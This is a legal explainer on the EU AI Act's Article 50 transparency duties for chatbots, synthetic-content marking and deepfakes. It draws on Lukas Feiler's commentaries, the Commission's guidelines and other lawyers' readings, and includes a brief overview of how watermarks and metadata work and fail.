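# Lukas Feiler on the EU AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes

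## Feiler's commentary and the structure of Article 50

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates by degree of risk, prohibiting some practices, setting detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and leaving most other software with few rules. Article 50 addresses a separate risk, that people fail to notice they are talking to a machine or mistake its output for something authentic. It requires companies that make chatbots to ensure users know they are talking to a machine, companies that make generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes or certain published texts to label them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

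The article fills about a page and leaves a lot to interpretation. It does not specify when it is "obvious" that a user is talking to a chatbot, how much editing still counts as "standard", or what an editor must do for a text to count as human-reviewed. European lawyers consult commentaries on such questions, which are books that explain a statute article by article. Lukas Feiler, a technology lawyer in Vienna, has co-written one on the AI Act.

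### Feiler's practice and his books

Feiler is a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, where he works mainly as a litigator and leads the Vienna office's AI desk. According to Baker McKenzie's *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, he has acted in more than 25 cases against the data protection activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb, and has defended a financial company against a claim that it disclose the logic of its anti-money-laundering AI tool. He has also represented Google before the EU Court of Justice and a very large online platform before the EU's General Court, which is relevant when weighing his views on duties that fall on such companies. Before turning to law, he wrote software and ran computer systems in Vienna, Leeds and New York. He now also teaches AI and data protection law at the University of Vienna and the Sigmund Freud University Vienna, and his IAPP speaker profile, *Lukas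 Feiler, CIPP/E*, lists several books he co-wrote on data protection, cyber security and the AI Act.

The most recent of the AI Act books is *The EU AI Act* by Feiler, Nikolaus Forgó and Michaela Nebel, a 501-page commentary published in October 2025. The publisher aims it at businesses looking for first guidance as well as at lawyers and judges. It opens with an introduction to the whole Act and then discusses the articles in order. The discussion of Article 50 runs from page 273 to page 280. The introduction also covers the subject when discussing the classification of AI systems by risk (page 34), the duties of providers (page 40) and the duties of deployers (page 46).

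Eight pages is short for a commentary on Article 50, which has many open terms, but some of them are probably explained in the book's commentary on Article 3. That commentary runs to about forty pages and covers the Act's definitions, including "provider", "deployer" and "deep fake". Feiler had already written about the definitions with Beat König, in a chapter of *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024), a larger commentary that Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, Forgó and Peggy Valcke edited for Wolters Kluwer. Another lawyer, Thomas Gils, wrote that volume's chapter on Article 50, which is nearly fifty pages long.

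Only the contents pages of the two commentaries are freely available. Globe Law and Business, which published the 2025 book, has posted the table of contents but sells the full text. The contents pages show where Feiler and his co-authors discuss Article 50 and under what headings, but not what they conclude. The interpretations below therefore come from the Act's wording, the European Commission and other named lawyers, and are attributed to Feiler only where a public source links him to them.

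Feiler's introduction puts the providers' duties under the heading "GenAI systems pursuant to Article 50". This is slightly too narrow, because the chatbot duty applies to systems that interact with people, whether or not they generate content. The European Commission's official interpretation of Article 50, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), includes humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among its examples of interactive systems.

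### Who owes what to whom

Article 50 places the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 on providers, roughly the makers of AI systems, and those in paragraphs 3 and 4 on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems. The table follows the 2024 wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must do | Main exceptions |
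|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people | The people who interact with the system | Design the system so that these people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious; certain law-enforcement systems |
| 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | Anyone who comes across the output, by way of detection software | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make its AI origin detectable | Assistance with standard editing; no substantial change to the input; law enforcement |
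| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems | The people exposed to the system | Tell them that the system is in operation | Law enforcement |
| 50(4), first part | Deployers who use AI to make deepfakes | The audience | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Law enforcement; a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| 50(4), second part | Deployers who use AI for text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The readers | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Human review or editorial control, if someone also holds editorial responsibility; law enforcement |

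Paragraph 3 covers systems that use biometric data to infer emotions or sort people into categories. Deployers must inform the people exposed to these systems and comply with data protection law.

The second paragraph of Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, which may be invisible to a person looking at the image. The fourth requires a deepfake label that reaches that person directly. One image can therefore need both, and the two duties can fall on different companies.

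Paragraph 5 requires the information under all four duties to be given in a clear and distinguishable manner, no later than a person's first interaction or exposure, and in a form that meets the applicable accessibility rules. Paragraph 6 keeps other transparency law in place. Disclosure also does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. An employer who tells staff that software is reading their emotions may still be breaking the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

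### Provider and deployer in one company

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether free or paid. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets "authority" as responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, which does not require technical control.

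Suppose an advertising company builds its own image generator and uses it to put a convincing likeness of a celebrity in a commercial. As the generator's provider, the company must ensure that the images carry a machine-readable mark. As its deployer, the company must also tell viewers that the likeness is artificial. If the generator works through a chat window, the chatbot duty may also apply, since the duties are cumulative.

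Small changes to these facts can change who has which duty. If the company buys the generator from a software firm, that firm is the provider and must mark the output, while the advertising company only has to label it. If the advertising company retrains the bought generator on new data and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The designers on its staff are not separate deployers, and neither is the client who ordered the commercial, as long as the client takes no part in deciding whether and how the company uses AI. A platform or broadcaster that only carries the finished commercial has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages such companies to leave marks and labels intact.

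Paragraph 1 binds only providers. If a shop installs a software firm's ready-made chatbot under the firm's brand, the firm must build in the notice, and the shop owes its customers none under that paragraph. But a shop that has a chatbot developed for it and runs it under its own trademark fits the definition of a provider. The brand on a chatbot can therefore decide who is liable, which is one reason the chapters on definitions matter for Article 50.

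The deployer's duties do not apply to private individuals. The Commission reads this exemption broadly, and its examples of exempt use include deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. People who regularly earn money from the activity are not exempt. Releasing a system as open source does not exempt it from Article 50. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if people use its output in the EU. It covers foreign deployers if they foresee that their content will be used in the EU, for instance because they post a deepfake on the open internet.

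### Dates, fines and enforcement

All systems within the scope of Article 50 had to comply from 2 August 2026, regardless of when they came onto the market. The exception was that providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to introduce machine-readable marking. Deepfakes made before August do not need to be labelled retroactively. For public-interest text, the duty depends on the publication date, so an article that an AI system wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label.

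A breach can lead to a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion risks up to EUR 60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of EUR 10 million faces at most EUR 300,000. EU institutions can be fined up to EUR 750,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and how far the offender cooperated.

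National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, are responsible for most enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. When the same company provides both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, such as a chatbot, the Commission's AI Office supervises the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2. It supervises those in paragraphs 3 and 4 only if the company is also a deployer.

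Private individuals have a weaker position. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act's section on remedies has two other articles, on explanations of individual decisions and on the protection of people who report infringements. None of the three gives a deceived user a claim for damages, so such a user would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on liability or consumer protection. Feiler and colleagues cover the subject in a section of the introduction titled "Liability law and enforcement by private individuals", on page 58. They also comment on Article 110, which amends the EU directive that lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups.

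### What binds and what only persuades

Four kinds of text now bear on the meaning of Article 50. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, ranks three of them: the Act is binding, the Guidelines offer non-binding interpretation, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. A commentary, the fourth kind, ranks formally below all three. Its influence depends on its arguments, which judges are free to adopt or ignore. Only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

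The Guidelines have more influence in practice than "non-binding" suggests. When they were still a draft, the law firm William Fry predicted in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* that national authorities and the AI Office would follow them closely and have to justify any departure. This is plausible, especially for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and would be departing from its own institution's position. A company that disagrees with the Commission can still go to court, but it will probably have to defend itself against a regulator first.

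The Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May and took comments until 3 June. On 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply, it approved the content of the final text, and many accounts give this as the date of adoption. However, the decision itself, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), states that formal adoption would follow once all translations were ready, and that the Guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 languages and refers to it as adopted, but gives no separate date for the adoption.

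Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in a process organised by the AI Office, with input from AI companies, civil-society groups and academics. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by the Portuguese firm Morais Leitão, the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. The Commission found it adequate in an opinion of 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, agreed a day later. The code has a section on marking for providers and a section on labelling for deployers. A company can sign either or both, but must accept every commitment in a section it signs.

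When a company has signed the Code, the authorities will concentrate on whether it has done what the Code requires, and they may count its efforts in its favour when they set a fine. The European Commission expects companies that don't sign to show compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, and warns them to expect more requests for information. Morais Leitão and Orrick both point out that adherence to the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Code covers only marking and labelling. For the duties on chatbots and emotion recognition, the Commission lets companies choose their own measures, with the Guidelines as the reference point.

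Feiler, Forgó and Nebel published their commentary seven months before the draft Guidelines and eight months before the Code. They also wrote before the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amending law that gave older generative systems an extra four months. Their eight-page commentary therefore covers the original statute and could not take account of the Commission's examples.

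## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that are "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious or if the law authorises the system for fighting crime. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the rule from the consolidated text of July 2026.

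Before the English commentary, Feiler and Forgó published a 656-page German book on the Act, *KI-VO* (2024), which Facultas' *Wissen* (2025) advertises as giving clear answers to open questions. Both books are for sale, so I compare the readings of the Commission and other lawyers here.

For example, a bank might hire a software firm to build a chat assistant, which the bank names Anna and puts on its public website under its own brand. Anna answers questions about cards and accounts and passes harder conversations to staff.

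### Which systems interact directly with people

The European Commission splits the phrase into four conditions: the software must be an AI system, its purpose must include interaction, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a human being. An out-of-office email fails the first condition because it isn't AI. A menu that returns fixed answers to fixed questions fails it too, so if Anna were only such a menu, the bank would not have to give notice.

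Interaction means a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may start the exchange. A spam filter or a face-recognition gate only takes in data, so neither counts. The Commission's list of excluded tools doesn't fit this test neatly, because it includes route planners that answer a single query, even though their users also type something in and get a tailored reply. These planners are probably excluded because the exchange must have a "genuine conversational or responsive character", which leaves it unclear whether search boxes and forms that use AI to compose an answer count.

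Whether the customer is dealing directly with the AI matters most for Anna, because the bank's staff also take part in the conversations. If an employee reads an AI tool's draft reply, corrects it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and paragraph 1 does not apply. But the duty remains if a human merely could step in. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the Commission requires disclosure for the AI replies, unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them as the customer's main contact.

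Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* reaches the same result by comparison with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Under both rules, an employee who just copies and pastes the machine's suggestion doesn't count as human involvement. Lexgo also points out that the comparison is limited, because Article 22 concerns who determines a decision, while Article 50(1) concerns who the person is communicating with. The bank would therefore still owe a notice if Anna wrote the messages and sent them to the customer, even if a bank employee personally approved every refund.

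When Anna handles the opening question and an employee then takes over, the duty covers Anna's part. The bank would do well to show where the change happens, because an AI banner that stays above the employee's messages misleads the customer into thinking they are still dealing with an AI system. The customer also needs to know if the conversation later returns to Anna.

### A duty of design, and what happens if someone removes the notice

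Paragraph 1 governs how the provider builds the system. The Commission's original proposal already placed the duty to disclose on providers. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that liability for undisclosed bots fell on providers, not on users or platforms. It also criticised the proposal for assuming that a vendor assembles a chatbot and resells it, when programming interfaces were making such systems easy for others to configure.

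The criticism applies to Anna. The bank is not a software company, but it had the assistant developed and runs it under its own name, so it is the provider. The company that supplies the underlying language model has no duty to Anna's users under paragraph 1, though the Commission encourages model makers to build in measures that help. Other functions can trigger other duties. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose talking avatar also infers customers' stress from their faces and voices and writes market commentary. That product could trigger every duty in Article 50, with the duties split between the vendor and the firm.

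The notice must be in place when the system goes into service, and the provider must make sure that it keeps working throughout the system's life, whoever the deployer is. Suppose the bank instead buys a ready-made assistant that runs under the software firm's brand, and a bank employee deletes the opening notice. The Commission's explanation of paragraph 1 does not discuss this case. It makes the software firm responsible for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", which suggests that the firm is not responsible for others' later changes. The bank is only a deployer, and paragraph 1 does not bind deployers, so on a literal reading nobody would be in breach even though customers would get no notice.

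The gap is probably narrower than that. The bank could be treated as the provider of a new system, as if it had retrained the assistant and put it into service under its own name, but deleting a line of text is a far smaller change. Consumer law may also apply, because it prohibits traders from misleading people about the main characteristics of a product or service. That argument is strong for a companion app, where the customer pays for the AI itself, and weaker for a bank's help desk.

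The software firm also has reason to stop clients from removing the notice, because a system that lets them switch it off is arguably not designed to inform people at all. The firm can fix the notice into the interface and forbid its removal by contract. KPMG Law recommends a written matrix of roles for every AI system, covering the system provider, the integrator and the business that operates it, among others, and supplier contracts that match. The Commission also expects providers to design systems that disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it, a safeguard that would remain even if a client deleted the banner.

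### What the notice must convey, and when

The provider may choose the technique but must state explicitly that the other party in the conversation is artificial. Under the general standard of Article 50(5), the information must also be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction or exposure.

The Commission takes "clear" to mean that people notice the information, understand it easily and can access it. It takes "distinguishable" to mean that they can easily tell the information apart from other information and from its surroundings. A notice that people easily miss in normal use fails these requirements, whatever its wording. The Commission's examples apply to Anna as follows.

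| Notice | Enough on its own? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You are interacting with an AI system", next to the chat field | Yes | Plain words at the point of interaction |
| A clause in the bank's terms of use | No | Customers often don't read the terms |
| "Anna, your assistant" | No | A human can be an assistant too |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | Customers can't tell which services |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No | It names a technology and leaves the customer to draw the conclusion |
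| An invisible watermark in the replies | No | Customers can't perceive it |
| A tone at the start of a phone call | No | The tone needs spoken words with it |

The bank may keep the name Anna because paragraph 1 does not prohibit human names. However, a misleading name cannot serve as the disclosure, and it makes a plain statement more necessary.

"First interaction" means each person's first interaction, so a notice to one customer does not cover the next. The Commission expects at least one notice at the start of each session. It thinks a single prominent notice is enough in most cases, partly because people stop noticing banners that appear all the time. It thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include financial advice, insurance, complaints handling, AI companions, and conversations with children or elderly people. Anna could therefore answer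 a question about opening hours after one notice at the start, but would probably have to repeat the notice during a long conversation about investments or a complaint.

For accessibility, Article 50 refers to existing law and adds no new technical requirements. That law includes the directives on accessible public-sector websites and on accessible products and services, the second of which covers consumer banking. But the Commission asks providers to adapt the notice for vulnerable people who are reasonably likely to interact with the system, even if it does not target them. This applies to any system open to the general public. For Anna, that means a notice that screen readers can read aloud, in wording simple enough for a teenager with a first bank account.

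If Anna also helps make decisions about customers and counts as a high-risk system, the bank must also tell them about that under a different article. It can put both pieces of information in one notice.

### When the AI is obvious

Legislators tightened the obviousness exception while negotiating the Act. An earlier draft, quoted in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024), exempted systems where the AI was obvious "from the circumstances and the context of use", but didn't specify to whom. Under the final text, it must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission derives this standard from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law and wants authorities to interpret the two consistently.

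A provider that relies on the exception has to show that it applies. It first identifies who will use the system, including people outside the target group who can foreseeably reach it. It then asks how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is, and whether this person would recognise the AI. The expected level of knowledge and attention is higher for professional users and lower for children, elderly people, people with disabilities and people with little experience of digital technology. Design also matters, because visible mechanical parts or a robotic voice make the AI more obvious, while a human-sounding voice or a photograph of a person makes it less so.

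The Commission reads the exception narrowly, mainly because the exception takes away a protection and people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from humans. People can know that chatbots exist without recognising one in a conversation. The Commission therefore limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. Its examples are code assistants that only professional developers can use, internal assistants for trained staff, diagnostic tools for trained health professionals, AI that only helps to run a home appliance, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. It refuses the exception to lifelike robot pets, realistic avatars in virtual reality, and help-desk chatbots whose replies users may take for human ones.

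The Commission goes further than the Act's wording by holding that a provider cannot rely on the exception at all if the public using the system includes vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. A test based on an average person normally accepts that some people will miss what the average person sees. If the presence of any vulnerable group rules out the exception, it will rarely apply to consumer products. The Commission can point to recital 132, which asks providers to take vulnerable groups into account, but a court could read the recital as a rule about how to word the notice, not about when a provider may omit it.

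Others have read the exception for obvious AI more generously. Thomas Schreiber, of the AI service desk at the Austrian regulator RTR, used Siri and Alexa as examples of obvious AI in an undated presentation. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's approach, since children and elderly people talk to both. KPMG Law reads the exception narrowly, as the Commission does, but suggests that a cartoon robot beside the text field might make a chatbot recognisable, while a common human name or a human-like voice might not. The robot would probably not satisfy the Commission on a public website.

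Anna fails even the more generous test. It has a human name, anyone can use it, and real employees write in the same chat window, so a careful customer could reasonably think Anna might be one of them. A version that only trained bank employees could use would probably qualify for the exception. For the public version, the legal dispute matters less than it seems, because a notice takes only one line of text, while wrongly relying on the exception can lead to a fine. National authorities also seem likely to start from the Commission's reading. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, for example, describes the Guidelines as key for providers, deployers and authorities.

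### The exception for law enforcement

A provider may omit the notice if the law authorises the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences, with safeguards for other people's rights. For example, an AI undercover agent that talks to suspects online would be useless if they had to be told it was an AI. The authorisation can come from EU or national law, which must specify the purposes and circumstances of use but need not name the software. In the Commission's reading, the exception can also cover public authorities other than the police. If an authority also uses the system for ordinary purposes, people who interact with it in that context must get the notice.

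The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report a crime. Police chatbots and telephone hotlines are the clearest cases, but the Commission also lists fraud-reporting hotlines and portals run by financial institutions. If a customer reports a stolen card or a forged transfer to Anna, the bank cannot justify a missing notice on the ground that it is fighting fraud.

### AI agents and the people they meet

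An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, and may contact people who have never seen the provider's website. Suppose the bank extends Anna so that it can dispute a card payment by emailing the shop. The shop employee who opens the email will not have seen the notice in the bank's chat window.

The duty covers the people an AI agent encounters as well as the user who instructs it. The Commission accepts that a provider cannot always predict whom an agent will encounter. A provider that can't reliably tell must build and instruct the agent to identify itself as AI whenever contact with a human is reasonably likely. Paragraph 1 does not apply to communication between machines as long as the output is not meant to reach a person. At important steps, such as asking for authorisation or reporting a result, agents should also remind their own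 users that they are dealing with AI.

The Commission adds that an AI agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts, as well as that it is AI. Paragraph 1 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The addition is sensible, because a shop that gets a demand from an unknown agent needs to know whose demand it is, but an authority would have little basis in the statute for fining a provider solely because its agent didn't disclose this. The Commission points to electronic credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets as a way to make such disclosures verifiable.

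A customer may also send their own AI agent to the bank's chat. The agent and Anna need not tell each other that they are AI systems. But once Anna passes the conversation to an employee, the agent must tell that employee that it is an AI system. The agent's provider, not the bank or the customer, must have built it to do so.

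## Marking synthetic content so that machines can detect it

Article 50(2) protects people who may come across an AI system's output without ever interacting with the system. The technique providers use to mark synthetic content and make it detectable must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

Suppose a small firm sells a photo app under its own name. The app runs on an image model that the firm rents from a larger company, and a hotel uses the app to prepare pictures for its website.

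### Which outputs need a mark

The duty's opening words mention only "generating" content, so read literally they would leave out an app that swaps a face in an existing photo. *To what extent are the transparency obligations of Art. 50(2) and (4)* (Christiansen, 2026), a Lund University master's thesis that compares several commentaries, treats this as a drafting slip, since the same sentence later refers to "manipulated" output. The European Commission also reads the duty as covering both generated and manipulated content, as well as content that mixes human and AI work. A video needs marks in both the picture and the sound. A report that an AI agent writes for its user needs a mark, but the agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests don't.

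The Commission excludes source code, single words and image captions, messages that only machines read, playlists of existing songs, and plain sensor recordings from the marking duty. In film or game production, only the final output needs a mark. Real-time content that nobody records, such as a scene in a virtual-reality game, may go unmarked if marking isn't feasible and users know that AI is generating it. Industrial and business-to-business systems also have an exemption, which the Commission calls narrow in its FAQ. It applies only if the output is strictly technical, only a pre-defined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations may see it, and it isn't meant to leave the company.

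None of these exclusions appears in Article 50(2), which makes exceptions only for certain editing and for law enforcement. The Commission derives most of them from the duty's purpose of preventing deception. A configuration file, for example, is unlikely to deceive many people. The industrial exemption is harder to justify. The Act lets providers consider costs when they choose a marking technique, but that does not mean they can omit the mark.

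### When one company supplies the model and another the finished system

The duty binds the provider of the AI system, not the maker of the underlying model. It therefore covers companies that build applications on other firms' models, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that most companies become providers without noticing. The photo firm must ensure that its app's pictures are marked, even though it has never trained a model. The bank in the previous section must do the same for the text its assistant Anna generates.

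The Commission allows the photo firm to rely on marking by the model supplier or a specialised service instead of developing its own watermark, but the firm must still be able to show that the result complies. If its app compresses pictures so heavily that the supplier's watermark disappears, the firm can't blame the supplier. It should test the finished pictures, and its contract should require the supplier to report changes to the marking.

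As with chatbot notices, the Commission encourages model makers to help with marking voluntarily, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that model makers and suppliers of marking tools can also sign the provider section of the Code of Practice. Their signing would make compliance easier for small firms that depend on them.

### Detectable by whom

The Act requires marks to be detectable, so the Commission expects providers to make a detector available for every marking technique, with results people can understand. It wants them to use public, industry-standard detectors that anyone can build into their own software and, ideally, run without sending the file elsewhere. Until such standards exist for watermarks, a provider may offer its own detector if it works with other providers' detectors.

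Lawyers have disagreed about whether paragraph 2 also requires a label that people can see. Christiansen cites the legal scholar Georg Borges for the view that the wording could mean this. In *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, Meding and Sorge (2024) reach a similar result from Article 50(5), which requires clear information for people, and consider a purely machine-readable mark deceptive. Christiansen finds the opposite reading stronger because paragraph 4 uses "disclose" where paragraph 2 uses "detectable". Also, only paragraph 4 has a lighter rule for art, which paragraph 2 would need too if it required a visible label.

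The Commission also treats visible labels as optional under paragraph 2. To reconcile this with Article 50(5), it interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens the detector to check a piece of content. This is a strained reading, because the person has already seen the content by then. The Commission's conclusion is more convincing than its explanation, because a visible label on all synthetic content would make the separate deepfake label largely redundant.

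It also means that the mark alone will inform few people, because hardly anyone runs a detector on every picture they see. Christiansen concludes that much depends on whether social networks read the marks and show the result.

### How the techniques work and fail

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. A photo app adds a statement that AI made the picture, computes a short digest of the image data, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites strip metadata from uploads, so missing metadata doesn't show that a human made the picture.

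A watermark is part of the content itself. For an image, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector can find. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can destroy the pattern, and a forger may be able to copy it onto a genuine photo to discredit the photo. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format easily defeats metadata, but developers often design watermarks to survive such changes. Christiansen's claim that these changes easily defeat most marks is therefore too broad where watermarks are concerned.

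Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to adjust. One common method works while the model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. The software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model more likely to choose tokens from one half. The detector counts the tokens from that half. Human text of *n* tokens contains about *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2.

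Suppose the nudge raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60%. A marked text of 50 tokens then contains about 30 favoured tokens, but roughly one human text in ten contains at least that many by chance. At 200 tokens, the marked text contains about 120, and fewer than one human text in 300 contains at least that many. Short texts therefore produce many false alarms or missed marks. Paraphrasing or translating a text replaces its tokens and can remove the watermark entirely.

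Fingerprinting and logging leave the content unchanged. The provider stores either a compact code computed from each output or the output itself, and later compares a suspect file with its records. There is no mark to remove, but substantial changes to the file can still prevent a match. Each provider can check only its own records, so someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to ask every provider in turn. Logs can also contain personal data. The Commission says providers should not process information about a file's creator for marking or detection, and should delete any other personal data as soon as the check is complete.

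### Four qualities and two layers

In the Commission's reading, a marking technique is effective if it detects its own marks and so helps people recognise artificial content. It is reliable if it does this accurately under normal conditions, and robust if it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if different companies' tools work together.

Signed metadata can be reliable and, with a shared standard, interoperable, but it isn't robust. A good image watermark is more robust, but often only its maker's detector can read it. The Code of Practice therefore assumes that no single technique currently meets all four requirements, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains, and generally calls for at least two layers. The basic layer is an imperceptible watermark. The second is usually metadata, which, according to the law firm Freshfields, must carry a secure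 digital signature and a time stamp. The watermark may survive a screenshot of the hotel's picture, which removes the metadata, while the metadata may still identify the source if editing has damaged the watermark.

Freshfields lists two cases in which one layer is enough: AI inside a closed physical product, and free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. Free-form text needs a watermark if it is longer than 200 tokens. For shorter texts, Freshfields writes that no watermark is needed, whereas Gleiss Lutz writes that the reliability requirements are less strict. The difference matters for Anna because most answers about cards and opening hours are shorter than 200 tokens.

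The Commission accepts a single technique if it meets all four requirements. A company that hasn't signed the Code could try to show that its own technique meets them, but it would be arguing against the Code's premise, which the Commission endorsed by finding the Code adequate.

All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so the photo firm can't excuse itself by saying it has no engineers who understand watermarks if suitable tools are on the market. It doesn't have to adopt a method that exists only in research papers, but it does have to update its marking as accepted practice improves. Cost is a separate limit, which applies when it is out of proportion to what marking would achieve. For instance, metadata alone may be enough for a car's navigation system if the output can't leave the car.

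This also helps with a dispute about how durable a mark must be. Christiansen reports that Mario Martini, co-editor of a German commentary, sees the word "ensure" as a sign that the mark must be permanently attached, while others consider this disproportionate. Under the Commission's approach, a provider must guard against removal as far as current technology allows. If one determined user stripped a watermark, that would not by itself prove a breach.

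*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) doubts that providers can comply by adding labels after generation. Its example is AI-assisted fact-checking, where editors repeatedly revise text and the same prompt can produce different answers, so nobody can reliably trace where each passage came from. This is a strong objection to a duty to record a text's full history, but the Commission, whose Guidelines appeared four months later, does not require such a record. In practice, repeated human editing can still weaken a text watermark until no detector finds it.

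### From sharpening a photo to replacing its background

The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit does not qualify if it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent.

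Suppose the hotel has a photo of its terrace with a car park behind it.

| Edit | Mark needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen the photo | No | Standard technical correction |
| Remove dust spots or red eyes | No | Corrects a fault caused by the camera |
| Colour an old black-and-white version | No | On the Commission's list of minor edits, although the AI chooses the colours |
| Blur or delete the car park | No | The list includes obscuring and deleting backgrounds |
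| Remove a guest from the terrace | Depends | Needed if the removal changes the meaning and substance |
| Replace the car park with a beach | Yes | The composite misrepresents the place |

The fourth row is hard to justify. Deleting the car park can mislead a traveller almost as much as replacing it, yet the Commission exempts deleted backgrounds regardless of what they showed. A court that considered the picture's meaning might disagree.

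The fifth row is difficult for the photo firm, which must decide in advance when its app adds a mark. Software can detect that someone has removed a person, but not whether that person mattered to the picture's meaning. The safest design is to mark every output of the object-removal tool and leave sharpening unmarked. The Commission allows this split because one app can perform both exempt and non-exempt edits.

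For text, the Commission exempts spellchecking, transcripts and translations but not summaries or substantial rewriting. Exempting translations is surprising, since the system produces every word anew. It makes sense only if preserving the meaning matters more than preserving the input.

### Meding and Sorge on phone photography

Kristof Meding, who works on computational law in Tübingen, and Christoph Sorge, a professor of legal informatics in Saarland, doubt that the law can separate real photos from manipulated ones so neatly. No digital photo shows exactly what the sensor recorded. Most camera sensors, they explain, record only one colour per pixel, and software estimates the rest. It then removes noise, corrects lens errors and adjusts the contrast. Phones also combine several exposures to capture both bright and dark areas.

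Some Samsung phones added texture to blurry pictures of the moon. Meding and Sorge don't regard such a picture as a deepfake in itself, because it shows the real moon and overcomes a technical limit. Their view changes if the software misidentifies something else as the moon, as it did when a Reddit user photographed a computer screen.

Google's "Best Take" is a harder case. The phone takes a series of group photos, and the software can replace one person's face with a better version from another shot. The final picture shows a moment that never happened, although everyone in it made those expressions within about ten seconds. This is usually harmless, but Meding and Sorge imagine a person who stops smiling when the others laugh at a joke at that person's expense. Restoring the smile would change what the picture shows about the group.

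They consider whether Google's Best Take, which combines several shots, is still standard editing. Panoramas also combine several shots, and using AI can't be decisive, or the exception for standard editing would be pointless. But Google markets Best Take as a special feature, and it deliberately changes a facial expression. They conclude that such a tool can produce deepfakes that fall outside the exception.

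The Commission includes "face replacement or substantial facial modification" among the changes that need a mark. This probably covers Best Take, although the Guidelines don't list it by name. Google could argue that the phrase means inserting someone else's face. The moon pictures are closer to the exempt category of filling in pixels for "enhanced clarity".

Meding and Sorge object to the exception for unaltered input on more technical grounds. They edit one photo in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. The root-mean-square colour difference from the original is 1.83 for both edits, although only the pistol changes the meaning. They read the Act as exempting an edit if either the data or the meaning stays largely the same, which could exempt the pistol. They therefore want legislators to delete the reference to input data.

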